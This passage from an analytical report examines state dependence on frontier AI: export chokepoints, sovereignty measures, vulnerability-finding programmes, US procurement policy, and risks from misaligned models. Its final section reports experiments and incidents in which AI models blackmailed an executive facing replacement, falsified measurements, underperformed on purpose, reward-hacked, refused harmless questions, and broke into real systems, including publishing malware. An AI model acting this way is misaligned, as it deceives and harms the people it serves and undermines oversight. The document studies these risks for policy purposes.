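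If Bryen is right, neither Meta nor the US government can switch off Svod's models, because Russia has its own copies of the weights. By contrast, Bryen writes that Russia lost access to Starlink, the American satellite internet service, and fell back on communications that are slower and easier to disrupt. A state that trails in AI can avoid such a cutoff by using models with open weights, but it still depends on what foreign companies choose to publish next and on chips it cannot make.

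In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) suppose that AI able to speed up military science needs far more computing than anyone has yet paid for. Only the United States and perhaps China could then build it, and other nations "could risk military irrelevancy" unless governments reached some kind of agreement. They also explain how a modest gap in ability might have a sudden effect. A military move, such as rerouting supplies, can look attractive at first and turn out badly several decisions later. A side whose models stop planning even one step too early will make a mistake that an opponent with better models avoids.

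OpenAI sells models to the Pentagon and gains if governments see computing power as vital to national strength. The paper is more cautious than that interest might suggest. It draws on interviews with senior security officials and experts, none of whom claimed they could predict the outcome, and it acknowledges that a country could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI. Its warning about irrelevancy applies only if powerful AI stays very expensive. If it becomes cheap, Pruet and colleagues worry instead about small groups developing dangerous weapons.

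### Weaponized interdependence

The June order fits the theory of weaponized interdependence, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published in 2019. They studied global networks such as the one that carries payment messages between banks. Traffic in these networks tends to pass through a few hubs, and a government with legal power over a hub can use it against other countries. The government can shut them out (the "chokepoint effect") or monitor what they send (the "panopticon effect").

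Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hubs are a handful of models and the cloud services that run them. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. The June order was an example of the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect is harder to document, but an official who puts questions to a model in a foreign data centre reveals what the ministry is working on, and the host government may have legal ways to obtain the record. Officials in a leading state can use domestic models, which keeps their questions inside the country, and no foreign government can order their supplier to cut them off.

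But the host's power has limits. Its companies depend on other countries, including the Netherlands for chip-printing machines and Taiwan for the factories that make the chips. Its decisions can also affect users at home, as when the June order took the models away from Americans as well as foreigners.

Using a chokepoint also encourages other countries to find alternatives. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS navigation signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone led others to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski expect something similar with AI. Moving away from American AI will probably take a long time, because about 70 percent of the national AI projects tracked by one think tank involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

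### The comparison with air power

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) offers a way to measure the leader's advantage. Clancy works at a University of Maryland security laboratory and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI, and they explain it by analogy with combat aircraft. A country that can buy jets but cannot design and build them will always rely on a foreign partner, and a country that flies from a borrowed airfield can lose the use of it.

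They propose to measure sovereignty with two fractions:

- the computing power a nation controls, divided by all the computing power it uses
- the frontier models it controls in each generation, divided by all the frontier models it has in that generation

They measure national power separately from sovereignty, by total computing and by how many frontier models a country has, including how many are from the latest generation. Sovereignty is the share of the computing a country uses that it controls. In an invented example, a leader that uses 10 units and controls 9 scores 0.9. An ally that uses 4 units and controls 1 scores 0.25, and would lose three-quarters of its capacity if its partner cut it off. A poor country that uses a tenth of a unit, all of it domestic, scores 1 but is still weak, which is why power needs its own measure. Only the leader does well on both measures, and this is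 much of the reason for thinking it safer.

Neither measure covers dependence in the strict sense, because neither counts the people who could still do the work if the models failed. A state could score 1 for sovereignty after dismissing all those people. The analogy with aircraft has a similar gap, because building a system at home protects a state from a foreign supplier but does little against sabotage. The United States led the design of the F-35, yet Schneider used it as an example of a fleet that hackers could ground.

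In Clancy and Naugle's model, each rival tries to sabotage the other's supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. They cite Iran's drone attacks on data centres, which, like airfields, are in fixed places that an enemy can find. The model is a diagram of causes and effects that they have not yet turned into a simulation.

### Repairing software first

A lead in AI could also help a state defend its networks. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. If the leading state's companies have such a model first, they can find and fix flaws in their own software before a rival has a model as good, and the rival will then have fewer ways in. This would weaken one of the premises of Schneider's paradox, that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace.

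In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, an attempt to do this. Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of Mythos Preview, so it gave the model to about 50 partners instead of releasing it generally. Many of the partners build or maintain widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month they found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By October Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

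Repairs have come much more slowly, at least in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The company said that most of the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws remained and that some repairs probably went uncounted. It also acknowledged that the maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

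The backlog has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes on November 2. The ledger had gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes in the previous eight weeks. Some findings were also of doubtful value. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

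The figure of 217 understates the whole project, since Mozilla made more repairs than that to a single version of Firefox. VulnCheck, a security vendor, traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and knew of only two that attackers had used. That could mean that most of the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders fixed them in time.

The argument also requires the leader to have a real head start. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Mozilla's results suggest that it does, although Mozilla compared it with an older Claude model rather than a competitor's. K3's performance in July suggests that the best open-weight model was still some way behind at turning flaws into attacks. But the gap is unlikely to last. Anthropic wrote in June that cheap, fast models with powerful hacking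 skills were "around the corner". If Anthropic is right, the lead will last months rather than years, and open-source maintainers are working far too slowly to make use of that time.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit stays with the leader. A repair to Firefox protects users in Moscow as well as in Washington. The leader gains most from searching software that only it can see, such as the code in its weapons and government networks, but no results from those searches are public. A state that is behind gets the public repairs free but still has to check its own government's software. A foreign security team that wants to use Anthropic's strongest models for that must apply to the company's vetting programme, and the company must obey American export law.

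Defenders can also come to depend on such a model. The June order disabled Mythos about two months after Glasswing began, while Glasswing's partners were still working through what Mythos had found.

### Familiar weaknesses, larger consequences

Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that AI does not bring new kinds of weakness to armed forces. If it did, a state leading in AI would face them before anyone knew how to defend against them. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, produced the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, using interviews and a closed workshop of experts. An enemy might corrupt training data, steal model weights, blind sensors, cut undersea cables or attack a data centre's power supply, but Kunertova regards all of these as extensions of existing cyber risks. In the future she thinks most plausible,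 NATO manages them with careful security and reliable power.

This conflicts with the view, reported earlier from Foreign Policy, that AI systems are prone to new kinds of failure. The disagreement is partly about wording, because poisoning a model's training data is an old kind of sabotage used on a new target. It matters less than it seems for a state deciding how far to rely on AI. Kunertova herself writes that the difference lies in the consequences, because a familiar attack does more damage once an alliance needs AI to see, decide and act. She also warns that complex systems make it hard to tell an enemy's interference from an ordinary malfunction.

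The experts thought people were the most vulnerable part of military AI and computing power the least. They worried about phishing, biased judgement, and staff losing skills as they hand more tasks to machines. Kunertova wants NATO to keep secondary systems for passing information and to rehearse with them. Her advice is close to Schneider's, although her view of the technology is more reassuring.

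### Safer than a laggard, more fragile than before

A state that leads in AI can be safer than one that lags behind and still be more fragile than it used to be. The previous section used invented strengths of 100 for a force without AI, 140 falling to 100 for an enabled force, and 160 falling to 60 for a dependent one. Suppose the rival has now adopted AI too, and its strength is 160 instead of 90.

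| | Own AI working | Own AI lost |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 behind | 60 behind |
| Enabled | 20 behind | 60 behind |
| Dependent | Level | 100 behind |

A military force that refuses to adopt AI keeps its old strength of 100, but that strength no longer protects it from rivals that use AI. This is the best argument for comparing a leader with a laggard, since a world without AI is no longer an option.

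But the enabled force is never worse off than the force that refuses AI, and it avoids the dependent force's worst outcome. The danger of falling behind is therefore a strong reason to adopt AI but a much weaker reason to discard older methods. Supporters of leading in AI could reply that an enabled force starts 20 behind whenever both sides' systems work, and that a state facing an equal rival cannot accept that disadvantage. Competition may then push both sides into dependence even if each would prefer to keep a fallback.

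A lead can also disappear faster than the dependence it created. Suppose two states are equally strong before either has AI, and one becomes dependent on AI while its rival still has a strength of 100. If the rival then catches up, the dependent state loses its advantage, and if its AI fails, it is 100 behind. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February that only a few countries produced frontier models but that many groups were not far behind. Rivals can also narrow the gap by stealing models or training on their outputs. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and had largely given up by 2000, because the knowledge had spread through academic papers and free software.

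One reply is that holding back would not stop this spread. A state that chose not to lead would face the same well-equipped rivals later, with less experience of using AI. Computing power also spreads more slowly than models, so the United States could remain a computing hub after losing its lead in model quality. It would then keep its leverage over countries that rent its computers, but this would not help an American office that had lost its model and had no one left to do the work.

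How a rival reacts depends partly on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues consider a country that is permanently behind and must decide whether to attack the leader's AI. An attack leaves the weaker country worse off than waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but waiting may look worse if one breakthrough would give the leader a decisive advantage. A lead is therefore most likely to provoke an attack when it offers the greatest safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* is based on the same concern.

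The United States, the leader in AI, has begun to adopt precautions suited to countries without frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise those countries to use at least two suppliers, keep an open-weight model on their own computers and practise switching to it. They point out that President Trump similarly instructed American agencies, in a national security memorandum of June 2026, to draw models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

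## The view that good procurement can contain the risk

Some officials accept that a military can become dangerously dependent on AI, but blame the way it buys and installs its models. They want the military to control its own copies, keep several suppliers and test each model before use. In their view, it could then rely heavily on AI with little fear that a company or an enemy would take the models away.

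In the worked example, the dependent force has a strength of 60 left when its AI fails. Schneider's advice to keep older methods in practice would raise that number. Better procurement is meant to make failure rarer and harder for an enemy to cause, without changing the strength that remains when it happens.

President Trump made this approach US policy on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced President Biden's memorandum on the same subject and covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others that do national security work.

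### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump accuses earlier administrations of having "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors", but signing more contracts is not enough to end such dependence. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, recalls that the Pentagon announced contracts with four frontier companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. When the Pentagon wanted alternatives to Claude on classified networks, it had contracts with several suppliers but had not installed their models.

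NSPM-11's central requirement is that no company or adversary be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that kept an off switch would fall short even if it promised never to use it. Agencies may meet the requirement through "contractual clauses or other means", but a contract binds only those who sign it, so keeping out a foreign intelligence service takes engineering. The requirement also doesn't oblige a company to supply its next model, so a developer could withhold the new version if it left the old one running.

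Agencies must also revise their buying procedures so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Frontier models are to be available "without delay", though the published text gives no number of days. Where commercial products don't suit a task, agencies may customise them or build their own. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must draw up standard testing methods, and the White House wants a test range for national security uses if Congress provides the money.

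As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against these policies. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year, such as for a mission-critical use, but must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

The waiver allows for cases in which an agency needs a company it is supposed to drop. Dropping a company also removes a possible fallback, so the government can cause the loss that a multi-vendor policy is meant to prevent. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, raises this problem in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations. With the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in mind, he asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

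The published text does not instruct agencies to keep older methods or practise working without AI. The training curriculum it requires teaches staff to use AI systems. The text defines "AI incident response" to include recovery after a system degrades or is attacked, but does not use the term in any of its instructions. A classified annex may include instructions on these points.

### The deadlines

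Four tasks were due on September 3, 90 days after Trump signed: the classified annex, a plan for secure computing, an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and a policy on AI in national security systems. Another seven were due on October 3, including the new buying procedures, the testing methods, and a joint strategy for AI security.

Neither the updated weapons directive nor the policy on national security systems appears to be public, though officials may have finished both by the deadline without releasing them. It is also unclear how many of the other tasks agencies completed on time, because the annex is meant to be secret and the testing methods go to White House officials before any publication.

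The directive matters because the current version, from 2023, has no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The policy on national security systems had an awkward start because Trump was reorganising one of the bodies responsible for it, the Committee on National Security Systems, that same month through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026).

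### How the remedies work

An ordinary chatbot runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a question or change the model overnight. With self-hosted weights, the military runs a copy of the model on its own computers, often with no outside connection, and the developer has no way to switch it off. But the military still needs a licence to keep using its copy, enough suitable chips, and engineers who can repair the system. If it rents the computers instead, the cloud company can interrupt the service.

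Self-hosting also makes secret changes easier to catch. Technicians can compute a short fingerprint, known as a cryptographic hash, from the whole file of weights at delivery and again later. Changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch shows that the file has changed. This check can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when they arrived.

Interchangeable models need a common interface, a layer of software that puts each request into the form a given model expects and returns the answer in a standard format. Engineers can then switch models by changing a setting, but they still have to test every task again, because they wrote their instructions to suit the old model and the new one may format answers differently or misuse a tool. A second model is therefore a much better fallback if it already handles some real work every day.

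The benefit of a second supplier also depends on what the models share. Suppose each of two models is unavailable 2 percent of the time. If their outages are unrelated, both are down 0.04 percent of the time (0.02 × 0.02). If half of each model's outages come from a platform that both use, both are down about 1 percent of the time, so the second supplier only halves the time without a model.

An open-weight reserve is a downloaded model that the military keeps ready on its own computers, so no supplier can withdraw it. It will usually be weaker than the best closed model, and it is useless if those computers are lost.

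Staged updates limit how far a bad version can spread. Engineers try a new release on a test network, then give it to a small group of users, and keep the old version ready to restore. If 5,000 of Maven's 100,000 users receive a faulty update first and someone notices the fault, the other 95,000 never get it. But if the Pentagon wants everyone to have each release within a month, three stages can last only about ten days each. A backdoor could also stay hidden through all three stages, because its trigger might never appear.

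In an acceptance test, the buyer runs a set of tasks and refuses the model if it falls below an agreed standard. Even if a model passes *n* randomly chosen cases without a failure, its true failure rate *r* could, at the usual 95 percent confidence, be as high as the value that satisfies (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean results show only that the model probably fails less than once in 1,000 cases. With 1,000 targets a day, as at the start of the Iran campaign, such a rate could still mean an error a day. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real use, but an enemy who chooses the inputs can make real use differ from the tests.

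| Remedy | Withdrawal | Tampering | Misalignment | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted weights | Protects the version already held | Reveals changes made after delivery | No effect | No effect |
| Interchangeable models | Strong, if the second model is installed and tested | Lets users compare answers | Helps only if the other model lacks the fault | Partial, because platforms and training may overlap |
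| Open-weight reserve | Strong, but with a weaker model | Allows inspection, by enemies too | No effect by itself | Partial |
| Staged updates | Keep the old version available | Limit the reach of a bad update | Limit the reach of a visible fault | Strong against faults in a new version |
| Acceptance tests | No effect | Miss hidden triggers | Catch only what appears in testing | Can stop a fault before it spreads |

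The remedies protect best against withdrawal, the harm that the dispute with Anthropic had brought to officials' attention. They protect much less against misalignment.

### The case for open-weight models

James Marks, a retired major general who once commanded the Army Intelligence Center, argues in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* (2026) that open-weight models give a military more control. He writes that no commander would accept a single point of failure in a weapon or a communications network. The providers of closed models can change them or restrict access overnight, whereas a military can inspect an open-weight model, adapt it and maintain it without the developer. Marks supports the Pentagon's use of several suppliers, some of which offer open weights.

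His main example is Fable 5, an Anthropic model that reportedly declined harmless questions about biology, including basic ones about mitochondria. But he is describing a product for the public, and he gives no case of such a refusal hindering a military user. A developer also cannot change a closed model overnight if the military already runs its own copy on an isolated network. Self-hosting a closed model therefore gives the military much of the control that Marks wants, although open weights would also let it retrain the model and keep it after a contract ends.

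Open weights also have a military drawback that Marks doesn't discuss. An enemy can download the same model and practise deceiving it for months. The military could retrain its copy in secret, but the two versions would probably still share weaknesses.

Marks also warns that China will gain influence if it publishes open models and the United States doesn't. He cites the Chinese model Kimi K3 as evidence that the gap in ability is closing, at least for some kinds of coding. His warning is a reason for American companies to publish good open models, but it doesn't show that today's open models could take over the Pentagon's hardest work. K3 was well behind the best closed models in the July hacking tests.

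Several companies have money at stake in this debate. Reflection, one of the eight companies with a classified-network agreement, builds open-weight models. NVIDIA, another of the eight, sells the chips customers run them on. Anthropic, which Marks accuses of campaigning against open models, sells closed ones. Fortune's note on Marks lists his Army career and his work as a CNN analyst but no stake in an AI company.

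### A Senate bill on models in use

NSPM-11 does not specify how the Pentagon would learn of a problem that a supplier discovered after delivery. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act to address this. It would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more.

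As Vincent describes the bill, the defense secretary would have 180 days to issue reporting rules. Companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights and training, how they protect them, any suspected sabotage or theft, and any cases in which a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days.

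The sponsors want the bill for different reasons. Banks emphasises spies and insiders, while Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Their bill would do more about misalignment than most of NSPM-11's provisions, because it would make companies reveal what their models had done elsewhere.

But the seven days begin only when the company decides that a problem is material, and a week is a long time in a campaign as fast as the one in Iran. If developers can't see their models on classified networks, as Anthropic can't, they may also have little to report about military use, and the Pentagon would have to watch those systems itself.

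Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to put the main parts of NSPM-11 into law. In his half of the Council on Foreign Relations assessment, Nguyen argues that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do. The company, the president, the courts and Congress could each claim that power. He thinks Congress should set the limits, in part because a law is a more credible commitment. Until it does, the military could lose a supplier over another disagreement about permitted uses, however well its engineers have installed the models.

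### Speed and assurance

The same memorandum orders agencies to adopt frontier models without delay and to test them rigorously. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Nguyen disagrees and describes speed and safeguards as joint requirements. The Pentagon made a similar case in its 2022 guidance on responsible AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, the guidance holds that trustworthy systems reduce hesitation and so speed adoption.

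The two aims can both be met if there are enough testers, but the Pentagon has cut their numbers. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises an earlier GAO audit of the office that independently tests new weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, though the number had risen back to 45 by September. The list of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, and it lost its directorate for emerging technologies. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as being cancelled or finishing testing, and the office built up new cyber and space units. The auditors found a greater risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops.

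The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is smaller still. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The ten were a small sample of the more than 300 projects under way, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody would know when to go back to an older version or switch to another model.

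Buyers also need to know what they want a model to do before they can test it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases in depth at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies. Some companies had offered AI to agencies that had set no specific requirement for it, which left no obvious standard for an acceptance test. None of the four agencies systematically recorded lessons on matters such as data rights and testing terms, so one office could repeat another's mistakes. All four agreed to start recording these lessons systematically.

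This evidence shows that the Pentagon began with too few people to carry out the testing part of NSPM-11. Most of it predates the policy or comes from its first months, so it can't show that the policy has failed.

Even a well-staffed buyer can't use a contract to ensure that a model behaves well. Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, requires "steerable" systems, whose internal behaviour people can shape towards chosen objectives. A company can promise this sincerely and still deliver a model with a fault that neither side has found. Ending the contract punishes the company after the fault appears, although the threat gives it a reason to look harder beforehand. The memorandum also tells agencies to prioritise research on reliable and controllable AI, which acknowledges that they can't yet simply buy such systems.

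Horowitz sees more continuity between the policy and Biden's approach than the White House admits, and he approves of making commanders accountable for the AI they use. But he questions whether people will trust this White House to follow its own rules, because it has acted as if executive power had no limits.

### Dependence on a few companies

Buying from several vendors still leaves the state reliant on an industry it doesn't control. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, trace this reliance to a shift in defence policy. During the Second World War, government planners allocated scarce materials and set prices and wages. From the end of the 1970s, the government left more technology development to companies and gave up much of its own ability to build weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. It expected competition to bring faster and cheaper innovation.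 Instead, as budgets shrank after the Cold War, defence companies merged into a handful of dominant firms, and costs did not fall.

If AI companies merge in the same way, the choice of suppliers that NSPM-11 relies on could shrink. The memorandum calls for agencies to use small suppliers as well as large ones, but it can't keep those small suppliers in business or stop a larger rival from buying them.

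The Pentagon could replace every language model in Maven and still depend on Palantir, which owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although public money paid for its development. The platform holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web. Easy switching between models might even strengthen Palantir's position, because model suppliers would compete with one another while the platform stayed in place.

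Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, above all the data systems. They accept that this would be less efficient at first and cost more. Nguyen, by contrast, thinks the government cannot replicate frontier AI and must use contracts and partnerships to influence the companies that build it. The figures support him on the models themselves. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford research cited by GAO, up from 60 percent a year earlier.

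The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Toh and Mullins would still buy commercial models. A government that owned its data systems and the connections between them could switch both models and integrators more easily. NSPM-11 moves toward this by ordering agencies to set up shared exchanges for data and models, but it does not require them to own the platforms their forces work on.

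Either approach needs skilled people in government, and the Pentagon has been losing staff. The memorandum tells agencies to use special pay and hiring powers, and it creates a reserve of outside AI experts. Many of those experts would probably come from the companies whose products the government needs help judging.

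## The view that the models themselves may act against the state

Procurement rules can stop a supplier or an enemy from taking a model away, but they can't make the model behave as its users intend. Some researchers and employees of AI companies think this second problem is more serious. Even if a state held its own copies, kept several suppliers and faced no foreign attack, its models could still work against it. An essay on military AI, reposted by the Brazilian news site Ubiratã Online, supports adopting AI but points out that armed forces already guard against disloyal staff and may one day need similar protection against "AI insider threats".

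### From one flaw to many offices

The argument begins with how companies make models. They train a model by rewarding good answers rather than writing its aims into code, so engineers have to infer those aims from its behaviour. But a model that aims to help its users and one that has only learned what examiners reward may give identical answers in a test. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. In a September 2026 review of its models' conduct, Anthropic recalled that Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and then justified taking part in it in a simulated business.

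Tests have also become less informative. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. OpenAI researchers who read a model's written reasoning from late in its training struggled to tell even whether it thought it was being tested.

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a flaw in its aims is present wherever the state has installed the model. Suppose a ministry employs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal. On average it has one traitor, which governments have long experience of surviving, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. Now suppose the ministry instead uses 1,000 copies of one model, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous flaw in its aims. The average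 is still one flawed copy, but either none of the copies will have the flaw or all 1,000 will.

The example overstates how uniformly copies of a model behave. A shared flaw might appear only in certain tasks, and then only some of the time. Offices would then see scattered incidents, which they might mistake for unrelated errors.

A leading state is also among the first to run each new model on a large scale. Anthropic rated the chance of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", according to SOFX, a defence news site. Much of Anthropic's confidence came from the model's similarity to earlier ones that many people had already used without signs of trouble. A military that wants each new model within 30 days of release has little such experience to rely on, while a country that waits six months for an open-weight model can learn from what earlier users found.

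A new model sometimes behaves better than its predecessor. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted limits, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, and Claude Opus 5 did so in about 30 percent. Mythos 5 appears to have been an outlier, but Anthropic's pre-release checks had not detected misalignment that severe. A state that installs every release as soon as it appears will probably install an outlier eventually.

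A second company's model may share the flaw, because developers train on much of the same internet text and use similar methods. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all entered real computer systems without permission during tests in 2026. In the mildest case, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Google says the model stopped each time.

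Dependence matters most when someone discovers a fault in the model, since the obvious response is to switch it off. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile systems shot down two friendly aircraft, and the military effectively took the systems offline for the rest of the Iraq invasion. A force that had kept its older methods could do the same with a language model, but a force that depended on the model would have to either keep using it without trusting it or go back to doing the work by hand, which it could no longer do well. If many of its offices used that model, they would all face this choice at the same time.

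### Error, refusal, workaround and hidden aim

People use "misalignment" for conduct of very different seriousness, and much of the disagreement comes from treating it all alike.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Where people have observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Attempts the task and gets it wrong | Everywhere, including the Army's tests of Maven |
| Refusal | Openly declines the task | Public products, such as Fable 5's reported refusals of harmless biology questions |
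| Working around a restriction | Pursues the assigned task by means its users did not allow | Real websites and servers in 2026, some of them run by governments |
| Sustained pursuit of a hidden aim | Conceals a goal of its own and acts on it over time | Parts of it in staged experiments, with no public case in ordinary use |

A model's error or refusal can lead to deaths in wartime, but a model can err or refuse without having aims that conflict with its user's. The user can also see a refusal, and so can turn to another tool.

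A model that works around a restriction still has the goal its user gave it, so clearer instructions may be enough to stop it. In one cyber exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might not help with a model that had a hidden aim, because it could behave well until it had an opportunity to pursue that aim.

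People can also give a model behaviour that looks like disloyalty. In June 2026 users found that Anthropic had secretly limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help with AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that some called this "secret sabotage" and that the company reversed the policy. The developer chose these limits, so they are not evidence of the model's own aims. Secret loyalties planted by an insider or a foreign agency would not be evidence of those aims either.

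### Experiments on models that turn against their users

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known test of whether a model would act against the organisation it worked for. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of email at an invented company. In the main scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The Jerusalem Post reported that misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or its goals conflicted.

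Some versions gave the model the goal of advancing American industry and then had the company change course. A government that gave a model a patriotic mission could create the same kind of conflict when it changed its policy.

The rates are weak evidence of how often models would do this in real offices, because the researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This is evidence that the model was not just playing along with an obvious test, although its stated conclusion may not have driven its behaviour.

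Anthropic now attributes the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and it says that newer models no longer do it, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. In follow-up case studies, however, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a change to computer code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person to act for them. The motives it cites include protecting another model and steering a human colleague. These faults would matter more to a ministry than blackmail, because an official who relies on a model's records may never check them.

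Other laboratories' models have deceived testers too. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes tests in which GPT-5 gave auditors false measurements to avoid a regulatory violation and used tools it had promised not to touch. It also underperformed so that testers would not remove some of its abilities. GPT-5 did these things less often than an earlier OpenAI model, and the goals testers wrote into its instructions strongly affected its behavior.

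Ordinary training may produce such behaviour by accident. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Researchers trained an experimental model on real coding exercises that it could cheat on. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. The researchers had made cheating easier than normal, so the study shows how hidden aims might arise, but not how common they are.

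A related problem is that a model that has learned the wrong aims may be hard to correct. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Apollo Research found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally considered, without prompting, how its conduct in training would affect later models. It appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could reason the same way, and more training might then teach it to hide those goals instead of removing them.

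Public experiments in military settings are rare and mostly test the models' judgement. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run invented countries in a war game. All five showed some tendency to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. That is a reason not to let a model decide on war, but the researchers did not test whether any model was hiding a goal from its government. No one appears to have published a test for hidden aims in a model working inside a classified system such as Maven.

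### Incidents on real systems

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory concerns models that worked around restrictions. In the September review, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cyber exercises. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

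Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. While trying to solve its exercise, it published malicious software in a public library that programmers around the world use. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

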